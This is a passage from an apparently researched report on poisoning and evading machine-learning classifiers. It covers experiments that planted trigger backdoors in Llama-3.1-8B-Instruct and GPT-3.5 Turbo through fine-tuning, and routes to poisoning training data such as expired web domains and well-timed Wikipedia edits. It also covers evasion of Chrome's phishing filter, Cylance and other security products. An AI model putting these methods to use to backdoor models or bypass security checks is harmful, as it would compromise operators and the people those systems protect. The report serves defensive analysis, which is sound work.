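Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In another test, they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had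 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

They fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5 results,

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a hundredfold increase in the data, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises the number needed for 80% success by only about five. The curve gives lower totals than the experiments did (32 and 37), so it is a better guide to the trend than to the number itself. Training settings had a bigger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

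The backdoors were easier to remove than to prevent. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5, 100 examples that taught the opposite behaviour brought it below 30%. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not show that a backdoor would persist through the further training a developer would realistically do. They cite other work in which backdoors did persist, particularly in larger models.

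### A classifier with a small, curated training set

Souly and colleagues did not test classifiers, but their result probably applies best to a classifier that learns from a huge, open collection and faces an attacker who uses a distinctive trigger. If so, a mail provider that doubled its training data would gain little protection against a backdoor tied to an odd phrase. The result is much less relevant to attacks that lower overall accuracy, where additional clean data does counteract the poison. The CIFAR-10 experiments also do not settle whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters in an attack on a single chosen target, because the training set stayed the same size throughout.

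A fixed number of poisoned messages helps the operator when the training set is 5,000 messages that staff have selected and labelled. If a backdoor took 250 messages there too, they would make up 5% of the set, and somebody who read 100 messages at random would have a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one. The same check would almost certainly find nothing in the training data for the largest language model. Even in the smaller set, the reader might not recognise a poisoned message, because a polite business email with an unusual closing phrase doesn't stand out the way random tokens do.

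In the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker also controlled the labels, writing both the request and the answer. But a spammer restricted to clean-label poisoning has to put the trigger into harmless messages and hope that the filter learns to associate it with legitimate mail. StingRay shows that poisoning with correct labels can work, though the attack needed an average of 77 poison apps to get one malicious app through.

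A small curated set may also be only the last stage of training. Many operators start from a model pretrained on web pages that nobody curated to the same standard. An attacker could plant a backdoor through those pages without touching the 5,000 messages. The backdoor would have to survive fine-tuning, and the attacker would have to know long in advance what the model would classify.

### What the experiments grant the attacker

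Nearly all these success rates apply to poison that is already in place. For a real attack, the chance of success is roughly

q = P(enters the set) × P(survives cleaning) × P(is still there at the next training run) × s,

where each probability assumes that the previous step went well, and s is the success rate in the laboratory. The experiments mostly set the first three terms to one.

The cost of getting examples into a training set varies widely between products, but even where it is free, an attacker may have to submit many more examples than the attack needs. If a mail provider keeps one message in 1,000 for training, a spammer who needs 250 poisoned messages in the set has to send about 250,000.

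Suciu and colleagues tested their poisoning attack against labelling and cleaning. They altered existing Android apps to produce 19,632 poisoned ones, then submitted these to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. VirusTotal already flagged the original app for 7,785 of them, although the older dataset had listed it as harmless. Of the other 11,847, 89% kept a harmless label after being altered. The researchers then applied a defence that removes any training example that lowers the model's accuracy, and it stopped none of the 97 attacks they examined. A version that measured only the effect on the attacker's target input stopped 15%, but an operator could use it only after learning what that input was.

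Cleaning worked far better on the altered photographs, because Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had the poisoners' own software and could make as many training examples for their detector as they liked. Poisoned data is therefore much more likely to survive cleaning if the operator doesn't know how it was made. Poisoned examples also tend to resemble one another, especially if they share a trigger, so an operator who finds one may be able to find and delete the rest.

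Timing is the least studied of the three conditions. Souly and colleagues usually spread the poison evenly through the training data, and Xu and colleagues trained new models on a set that already contained it. If a provider discards mail after three months, an attacker would have to keep supplying fresh poison, and a provider that rarely retrains might never train on the poison.

These conditions reduce what poisoning is worth to an attacker. Suppose a backdoor works 80% of the time once it is in the training set, and the poison as a whole has an even chance at each of the three steps. The probability that the attack works is then q = 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.1. In the earlier example, the spammer with ten million messages valued poisoning at up to $500 when it had an even chance of working. With q = 0.1, that limit would fall to $100.

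## What it costs to reach a protected training set

Getting poison into a training set can take almost no effort, for a spammer whose mail the provider already collects, or as much as breaking into a well-defended company. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured what it takes to buy web domains that a dataset links to, and to edit Wikipedia just before one of its regular snapshots. The other entries in the table are rough judgements.

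| Route | Price | Skill | Delay | Risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying web domains that a dataset links to | From $60 a year | Low | Until somebody downloads the dataset and trains on it | Low, unless downloaders check the files |
| Editing a public page before it is copied | Almost nothing | Moderate, because timing matters | Up to 19 days for Wikipedia, then until training | High, but correcting the page doesn't change the copy |
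| Becoming a labeller | Little, since the job is paid | Low | Until the next training run | Moderate, since the employer can trace each label |
| Sending feedback used for retraining | The cost of the accounts | Low | From seconds to months | Low for one account, higher for hundreds acting together |
| Supplying a pretrained model | The cost of training or altering a model | High | Until a victim picks the model, which may never happen | Moderate, since anybody can inspect a public model |
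| Breaking into storage | Depends on the operator's security | High, unless the operator has left the data exposed | Until the next training run | High if the operator keeps logs and checks the data |

### Buying expired domains

Large public image datasets are often lists of web addresses and captions. Their maintainers don't distribute the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so users download them from the original websites. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users download something different from what the maintainers saw. The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses to the list.

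The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. In the table, the shares for $1,000 are minimums, and the last column multiplies each share by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
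|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
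| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost $60 a year. Older datasets generally have a larger share of their images for sale, but the same money buys far more images in the newer ones because they are so much bigger. If a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, an attacker gets much better value from the larger datasets.

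A dataset can be vulnerable on the day it is released. COYO-700M came out during the study, and $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some of its domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting web addresses.

Poison placed this way reaches only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. Even by this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

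The researchers also tested whether an attacker would need to control the captions. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each target, using only images they could have controlled by buying $1,000 worth of domains, and trained an image-and-text model on the result. The poisoned images caused a safety filter built on such a model to flag nine out of ten harmless target images as unsafe.

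Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC-3M, a speculator had bought one domain, which now served different pictures, but only to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images, so they could have missed a small attack.

### Editing Wikipedia before it is copied

Wikipedia makes a copy of the whole encyclopedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, and people who train models on Wikipedia use these copies. Editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next copy. But an edit made just before the copying program reaches the page stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning.

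The program works through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at about the same speed each time. If it reached an article six hours into the previous run, it will probably reach it about six hours into the next one. The researchers estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour, and about 32% of the edits that editors undo stay up longer than that.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculates that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the copy used for training, allowing for edits made too early or too late. The share was higher in 22 of 35 other languages, and the median was 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and the calculation ignores bans and limits on how fast one person can edit.

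At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into one copy would take about 3,850 edits in less than a day, which would probably get the attacker banned. An attacker could more plausibly make a few edits to quiet pages. Poisoning Wikipedia matters to text classifiers mainly through pretrained models such as BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train it.

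### Labellers, feedback, models and storage

If a company pays outsiders to label its data, an attacker can reach the training set by getting hired as a labeller, and is paid for the work. But a labeller can mislabel only the examples the company assigns, and must mislabel enough of them to affect the model without standing out from other labellers.

Sending feedback is even easier where users can label data themselves, such as by reporting spam. How soon that feedback affects the model depends on the product. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned as it talked to people, and Raff and colleagues describe how Twitter users taught it to produce racist tweets. If a mail provider retrained its model every quarter, the same users would have to wait much longer.

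Uploading a model to a public repository takes little effort, but the attacker then has to persuade somebody to use it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and were still finding some a year later. These files ran harmful code when a user opened them. The findings show that attackers use model repositories, but not that they use them to distribute classifiers altered to make wrong decisions. Loading model files in a safe mode blocks hidden code but does not remove a backdoor in the parameters. Testing can also miss a backdoor. For example, researchers have built models that misbehave only after a developer compresses them to run on cheaper hardware.

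The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns that training data is often stored in one place so that the training program can read it efficiently. One break-in may therefore expose all of it. Sometimes no break-in is necessary. Raff and colleagues describe a face-recognition company whose misconfigured web service let anyone obtain its training data and code, although being able to copy data doesn't mean being able to change it.

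Smith and Ingram argue that if an attacker already has access, ordinary intrusions into AI systems are often more practical than mathematical attacks. But getting that access takes most of the effort. An intruder who has it may also have quicker options than poisoning the training data, such as switching off the filter.

### What each protection closes

Access control limits who can read or change the stored data, which makes a break-in harder and keeps labellers from reaching examples not assigned to them. It doesn't stop attacks made through web domains, Wikipedia edits or user feedback, because these use access the public already has.

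The maintainers can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, so users can discard any download that doesn't match. Hashes don't help if the picture was already malicious when the maintainers computed its hash.

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who then added hashes to six datasets: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION collections in the table. The researchers also added an optional check to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But most download programs ignored the hashes that FaceScrub and PubFig already had, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

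Checking hashes can also exclude many harmless pictures. Of CC-3M's original 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A user who insisted on exact matches would be left with a third of the original dataset. Some hashes tolerate small changes, but attackers can alter a poisoned picture so that it still matches.

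A digital signature protects data that the operator already holds. Someone who changes a file can often replace its stored hash as well, but a valid signature requires a secret key. Raff and colleagues recommend signing each example together with its label, so that changing either invalidates the signature. The attacker can then affect only new data, either by altering an example before it is labelled, in which case the poison has to work despite a correct label, or by corrupting the labelling itself.

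Signing each example leaves some gaps. Data poisoned before signing still gets a valid signature, and anyone who steals the key can sign forgeries. An intruder could also delete or duplicate examples without invalidating any signatures. If every example of a new scam disappeared from a mail provider's data, the next filter might let that scam through. To detect such changes, the operator also has to sign the collection as a whole.

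Having several people label each item limits a dishonest labeller's influence, because colleagues will outvote false labels unless they make the same mistake or join in. It can also reduce the effect of false user reports if staff check them, but it doesn't stop clean-label poisoning.

Provenance records show where each example came from and who changed it. Once the operator finds one poisoned example, the records help trace others from the same source, but they don't keep poison out. An attacker can make tracing harder by spreading the poison over many accounts.

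Delaying the use of new data gives people time to notice a problem. Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia would remove 90% of malicious edits if it waited a day before finalising a copy and applied its trusted editors' corrections in the meantime, compared with 50% if it waited five minutes. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from badly timed edits, unless attackers used extra accounts to restore what editors had removed. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that it adopted either change. Waiting doesn't help much against poison that looks normal to a reader, and it leaves a spam filter out of date.

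Rolling the data back to an earlier version repairs damage from an attack by any route, provided the operator notices the attack and has a version from before it began. A company that downloaded poisoned pictures when it first built its dataset has no clean version to restore.

### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

Governments now recommend most of these measures. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, cites the research on domains and Wikipedia and calls both kinds of poisoning viable threats. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

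The NSA recommends keeping an append-only, signed record of the data and its origins. When someone crops or otherwise permanently changes an item, the new version becomes a separate entry. The operator verifies the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, aborts the run and audits the database. User feedback must meet the same security standards as other training data. Developers who start from someone else's model should ask for assurances that its training data contained no known poison. Organisations that can't check web-crawled data shouldn't use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

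Some of the NSA's guidance is doubtful. It suggests adding more clean data to outnumber the poison, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments this hardly increased the number of examples a backdoor required. The NSA also says that an abrupt change in a model's behaviour is more likely to indicate an attack, and a gradual one ordinary changes in the data. An attacker who knows this can work slowly, as Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006. The NSA also states that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", but omits the condition that nobody bans them or limits their edits.

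In March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and seven partner agencies expanded their guidance on AI supply chains. The guidance covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). None of this guidance specifies how much a company should spend. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 does propose priority levels from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, which also notes that many organisations lack the resources to manage these risks fully.

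### A firm that retrains every quarter

Suppose a mail provider keeps one message in 1,000 for training, which gives it 20,000 new messages a quarter. Three of its 60 labellers, chosen at random, label each message, and the provider accepts the majority's answer. It then signs the message and label together, and keeps a signed record of the whole collection. All these figures are invented.

An intruder who changes old messages will fail the check before the next training run. A spammer could bribe labellers instead. If each message went to one person, a single dishonest labeller would decide 333 labels a quarter. With three people per message, that labeller sees 1,000 messages but loses every vote, assuming the others are honest and make no mistakes. Five of the 60 would have to collude to control about as many labels as one person could before:

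20,000 × [C(5,2)·55 + C(5,3)] / C(60,3) ≈ 327,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The terms in the square brackets count the groups of three with two or three dishonest members.

Even then, the colluders can't choose which messages they get. If the spammer sent 200 of the quarter's messages, the five would decide the labels of only about three of them, far too few for a backdoor that needs 250 examples. The spammer in the earlier example, who valued poisoning at up to $500, could offer each of the five at most $100 to risk their job.

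The spammer could instead plant a clean-label backdoor by putting an odd phrase into harmless messages. Getting 250 of them into the training set would mean sending 250,000, which would cost $25 at a hundredth of a cent each. Every signature would be valid, and all three labellers would correctly mark the messages as legitimate. The backdoor might not work, since the figure of 250 comes from experiments on language models.

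If the poison arrives evenly throughout the quarter, it waits six weeks on average for the next training run. Holding new data back for another quarter would add three months to that wait, but it would also delay the filter's training on every new kind of spam by the same amount.

At 10 cents a label, using three labellers instead of one costs the firm an extra $4,000 a quarter, or $16,000 a year. A computer can sign 20,000 messages very quickly, so most of the cost of signatures comes from protecting the key and training staff to use it properly. If the firm discovers poison and returns to the previous quarter's data, it discards $6,000 worth of labels and has to run a filter trained without the last three months of spam.

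None of this spending stops the $25 attack, but a cheaper check might. The spammer's phrase would appear in 1.25% of the quarter's messages, so if it had rarely appeared before, a simple count of new phrases would reveal it.

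## Researchers' tests of deployed products

A spammer who can find out how a filter makes its decisions has little reason to poison its training data, even if doing so would cost only $25. Researchers have attacked several commercial classifiers to see how much an outsider can learn about them. They learned most from the answers that the services returned and from software that vendors had installed on customers' machines.

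### Surrogates trained on a service's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers for its customers. They opened an account, uploaded 50,000 labelled pictures of handwritten digits, and let the service choose and train a model. After 36 hours they could submit new digits and receive labels, but no scores. To act as attackers, they set aside the training pictures and started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad.

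A hundred digits are too few to train a useful surrogate, so the researchers generated more in the directions where the surrogate's output changed fastest. From each input x they made

x_new = x + λ·sgn(∂F_y/∂x),

where F_y is the surrogate's score for the label y that MetaMind had given x, and λ is a step of one-tenth of a pixel's range. They asked MetaMind to label the new inputs, retrained the surrogate on the larger set, and repeated the process. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 digits into 6,400.

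The finished surrogate classified only 67% of digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the inputs crafted on it fooled MetaMind. When the researchers started instead from 150 digits in the same public collection as MetaMind's training pictures, the rate rose to 84.24%, so using data that resembled the target's added less than six percentage points. Both tests allowed changes of 30% of each pixel's range, six times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used for photographs, although people could still read the digits.

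A surrogate also lets an attacker use the same queries for many attacks. The researchers used theirs to alter 10,000 digits, averaging less than one query per altered digit. The query attacks described earlier need new queries for every image.

Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google, using simpler surrogates. The altered inputs fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that labels for 800 inputs were enough to achieve the same success rates.

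The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts, and they informed all three companies. Ilyas and colleagues point out that customers were meant to train the Google service on their own data, unlike Google Cloud Vision, which Google had already trained. So although the services were real products, the researchers had created the classifiers for the experiment.

In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Arjun Bhagoji and co-authors attacked a deployed content moderation model hosted by Clarifai. They estimated gradients from the class probabilities that the service returned, rather than training a surrogate model, and used shortcuts to avoid querying it separately about every pixel. The attack succeeded without a copy of the model or access to its training data.

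### The phishing filter inside Google Chrome

A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can count queries and block suspicious accounts, but Google's phishing filter runs inside the Chrome browser, on a computer the attacker may own. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, Liang, Su and colleagues (2016) found that running the filter there gave attackers nearly white-box access to a classifier that was nominally a black box.

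Chrome first compared a page's address with lists of known malicious sites. If it found no match, a classifier applied 2,130 rules to the page. All but the first rule combined one to four features, such as a word in the text or a numeric web address. The classifier multiplied each rule's weight wᵢ by the product of its feature values, vᵢ, and added everything up:

s = w₁ + Σ wᵢ·vᵢ, and score = eˢ/(1 + eˢ).

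The browser queried Google's servers about a page only if its score reached 0.5, and otherwise treated the page as legitimate. A new phishing page that evaded the browser's classifier therefore also avoided whatever better classifier Google ran on its servers.

Google had tried to hide the rules by storing each feature as a hash. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result matches, which works much better against ordinary words than against a long random password. Liang and colleagues guessed words from large public text collections and recovered 815 of the 1,009 features within about a dozen hours. This gave them 84.8% of the rules in full, including most of those with large weights.

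Liang and colleagues could use the weights to calculate how much each edit would change a page's score. One rule had a weight of 2.52 and another −1.27. Without the constant w₁, a page that fully matched only the first rule would score 0.93. Fully matching the second as well would lower the score to 0.78, and another rule weighted −1.27 would bring it just below 0.5. A phisher could do these calculations privately and publish only the finished page. The researchers altered 100 real phishing pages by adding features that lowered the score or removing ones that raised it, and all 100 got past the filter.

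*Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested three attackers with progressively less information. The first knew the classifier's rules and weights, the second knew only the rules, and the third saw only the score. All three succeeded every time, in less than a second per page on average, without changing how the pages looked or worked. The third attacker could make unlimited queries, which is realistic for software running on the attacker's own machine but not for most online services. The altered pages also got past Bitdefender's TrafficLight, a browser add-on whose workings the researchers did not know, up to 81.25% of the time.

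By 2023, Google had strengthened its phishing filter with a neural network that classified each page from a shrunken screenshot. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, copied this 3.05-megabyte model out of the browser's memory. Its compact format did not support gradient calculations, so they rebuilt it in one that did. They altered 135 phishing pages that the network had caught, and all 135 then evaded it. They also found that the 2016 technique still worked on the older classifier. Miao and colleagues report that two simple defences would have let the new model catch most of the altered pages again.

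None of the researchers tried to poison Google's training data, since altering the phishing pages already worked every time. Liang and colleagues considered poisoning "very difficult, if not impossible", because Google trained the model offline on millions of samples from many sources. Lei and colleagues, however, say that Google retrained the filter daily on samples from the last three months of its classification data. If those samples included live phishing pages, criminals had written part of the training set, though they did not necessarily control the labels.

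### Cylance's antivirus

Antivirus products that work on the customer's machine have the same weakness. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published an attack on Cylance's antivirus, which used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the product could log a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. The model came with the product in encrypted form, and the software that used it revealed how to decrypt it. At first the researchers did not need to decrypt the model, because they could call the product's own scoring function and score as many files as they wanted without Cylance seeing.

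The model used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on text in the file. Skylight found that adding text copied from a certain legitimate program greatly raised a file's score. A well-known hacking tool went from −852 to 999. The same text disguised all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019, and nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

Once found, the method for evading Cylance worked on almost any malicious file, with no further queries or skilled work. A malware author would therefore have had almost no reason to poison Cylance's training set.

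Cylance reported a lower success rate of 50% from its own tests, and SecurityWeek wrote that the company played down the problem's impact. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, concluded in its advisory *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that finding a successful disguise would take little effort at either rate.

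Loeb (2019) pointed out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the researchers initially withheld the name of the program that supplied the text, to give Cylance time to fix the flaw. Cylance issued an automatic patch on 21 July, three days after publication. For the patch, Cylance made the software check for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw. On 7 September, Skylight wrote that the attack still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. It published the list of text the same day.

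The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop this text and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features would almost certainly still allow tampering, and that Skylight's method would probably reveal exploitable features in other vendors' products. It advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

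A vendor can also expose a classifier's scores without releasing its software. Proofpoint's mail filter for organisations wrote spam scores into message headers. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an outsider could collect these scores, train a copy of the model on them, and use the copy to design emails that would receive better scores.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title transposes two digits of the flaw's number, explains how senders could obtain the scores. If a sender wrote to an address that did not exist, the customer's mail server could send back an error message that included the headers, which contained the score. The message and its score together made one training example for a surrogate. By repeating this with different messages, a sender could build a training set without access to Proofpoint's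 own.

Proofpoint rated the flaw as low severity, 3.7 out of 10. It said the leaked number was an interim score that did not directly determine which mail was blocked. The company said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a newer engine that adapted to each recipient. It told customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before the mail reached servers that might return it. It gave them the option of removing the score header, which it said would not make the filter less effective.

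Proofpoint was defending its own product, but two of its points describe plausible obstacles to an attack. An interim score only imperfectly predicts whether a message will be delivered, and a surrogate trained on scores from one mailbox may not match a filter that adapts to another. Frequent updates offer less protection if most of the model stays the same, because the attacker can keep collecting scores. Neither the NVD entry nor Proofpoint's response gives the share of crafted messages that reached an inbox, so the evidence for an information leak is stronger than the evidence for a successful evasion.

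### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of security products cover whole systems, which combine machine learning with rules, behaviour monitoring and checks on the vendor's servers. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) reports an automated system, built from several AI agents, that altered malicious programs to evade seven commercial products. The researchers made 90 attempts against each product. They left the successful samples on machines connected to the vendors' services, then tested them again after a month.

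| Product | Undetected at first | Undetected after a month | Share of initial successes that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender | 87.8% | 76.7% | 87% |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 73.3% | 86% |
| McAfee | 84.4% | 83.3% | 99% |
| Kaspersky | 55.6% | 41.1% | 74% |
| Bitdefender | 50.0% | 37.8% | 76% |
| Avira | 43.3% | 38.9% | 90% |
| Elastic Security | 20.0% | 18.9% | 94% |

The gap between products is much larger than the effect of a month's updates. Attacks on the weakest product would have succeeded more than four times as often as attacks on the strongest. The figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the classifiers, because any layer of a product could have caught or missed a sample.

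The month's delay also gave the vendors a chance to learn. The researchers explain that such products automatically send suspicious files to the vendor, whose systems analyse them and write new detection rules. Vendors therefore routinely receive attackers' files, which is also the first step in poisoning. But the test measured only evasion, and most of the disguises still worked after the updates.

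Taking products apart may also be getting easier. Lei and colleagues described recovering a classifier's rules as labour-intensive. In June 2026, SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* described using a language model to map the detections, rules and models inside an installed security product. If such tools work reliably, vendors will be less able to rely on the effort of analysis to protect their products.

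*Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (2025) describes attacks on the way anti-malware products collect and record data about a file, so attackers may not need to fool the classifier. The researchers gave vendors 90 days to respond before publishing. Some issued patches or safer settings, while one did not consider the problem a vulnerability and agreed to publication.

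### How researchers choose targets

Researchers chose the products in these tests partly because they were accessible, so the sample is not random. Skylight chose Cylance because it was publicly available and a leading brand. Lei and colleagues considered several phishing detectors but concentrated on Chrome's because the others were inaccessible or did not reveal scores. They also tried to test whether attacks transferred to products other than TrafficLight, but gave up when they could not collect the results automatically. The success rates of 100% therefore come from a product that was unusually easy to study. Researchers are also more likely to publish a successful attack than a failed one.

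A successful test shows that a method works on a product, but not that a criminal would choose it. Researchers can publish a paper on rebuilding a neural network from a browser's memory, but a phisher only needs enough victims to see the page and may have an easier way to reach them. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues write in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that most research on adversarial examples studies neural networks in isolation. In a working product, an address list, a second filter or a member of staff may still catch an input that fools the network.

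The tests are also weak evidence of how practical poisoning is. Papernot and colleagues could demonstrate evasion on their own accounts without harming anyone. To demonstrate poisoning on a shared mail filter, researchers would have to damage a product that other people rely on, then wait for the vendor to retrain it. Even Carlini and colleagues, who showed that they could have poisoned public datasets, did not do so. Published product tests would therefore mostly show evasion even if poisoning worked just as well.

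## Attackers observed on live services

Criminals rarely publish their methods, so most evidence comes from the companies they attack. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) present three case studies: Facebook's defences against spam, phishing pages that confused a commercial detector, and a public contest in evading phishing detectors. They argue that real attackers mostly use simple tricks and guesswork instead of the optimisation methods researchers study. The case studies cover only evasion, so they can't show how often attackers try poisoning.

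### Facebook's four layers

A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence. The automation layer checks for scripts and bots, and the access layer checks for fake or stolen accounts. The activity layer compares what an account does, and how fast, with the behaviour of ordinary users. Only the application layer examines the content, using the kind of nudity and hate-speech classifiers that researchers usually attack.

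A blocked spammer can't tell which layer caused the block. The layers also share their results, so an account that looks slightly fake may get a lower limit on how fast it can post. Another component then determines whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times.

This makes the query attacks described earlier much harder. Binary search for a decision boundary relies on the answer changing only when the picture crosses that boundary. If the account's history also affects the answer, the attacker learns little about the picture from a block. Submitting thousands of nearly identical pictures would probably trigger the automation layer before the attacker learned much. Spreading them over many accounts might help, but each account would have to look genuine.

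The case study describes how Facebook built its defences, and one of its authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. It is good evidence that a spammer faces more than a single classifier, but it doesn't show how well the defences work because it gives no figures for how much spam gets through.

### A hundred phishing pages

For the second case study, a cybersecurity company gave the researchers access to the records of its phishing detector. The detector runs each page through several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare the page with known sites, and look for login forms. It then blocks or allows the page according to a confidence score. If the score is inconclusive, the page goes to human analysts, whose decisions help to improve the detector.

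Apruzzese and colleagues looked at pages imitating the 40 websites that phishers targeted most in July 2022. That month, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers had to review about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to mislead the classifiers. The rest were hard to classify because they looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because of a new logo.

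| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Overlaying forms or adding a grid of images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masking part of the page | 3 |

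The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Many of the tactics stop software from reading text in an image, which phishers had been doing for decades. None of the tactics requires knowledge of the classifiers.

However, the sample is a poor place to look for more sophisticated attacks, because a page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" score and never reached the analysts. An attacker who computed gradients would be aiming for that result. The researchers also can't rule out that someone used optimisation to produce one of the 100 pages, since they can't tell from a finished page how its author made it. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

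Because the analysts' decisions went back into the detector, the phishers also supplied some of its training data. But the analysts chose the labels, so a phisher who wanted to poison the detector would have been limited to clean-label attacks.

### An evasion contest with 42 days to run

The third case study was a 2021 contest that simulated an attack. Teams received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that each page looked the same to a visitor but evaded seven detectors. They could see each detector's score, and an evasion counted if the detector's estimated probability of phishing was below 0.1. The organisers ranked teams by how many evasions succeeded and how few queries they used.

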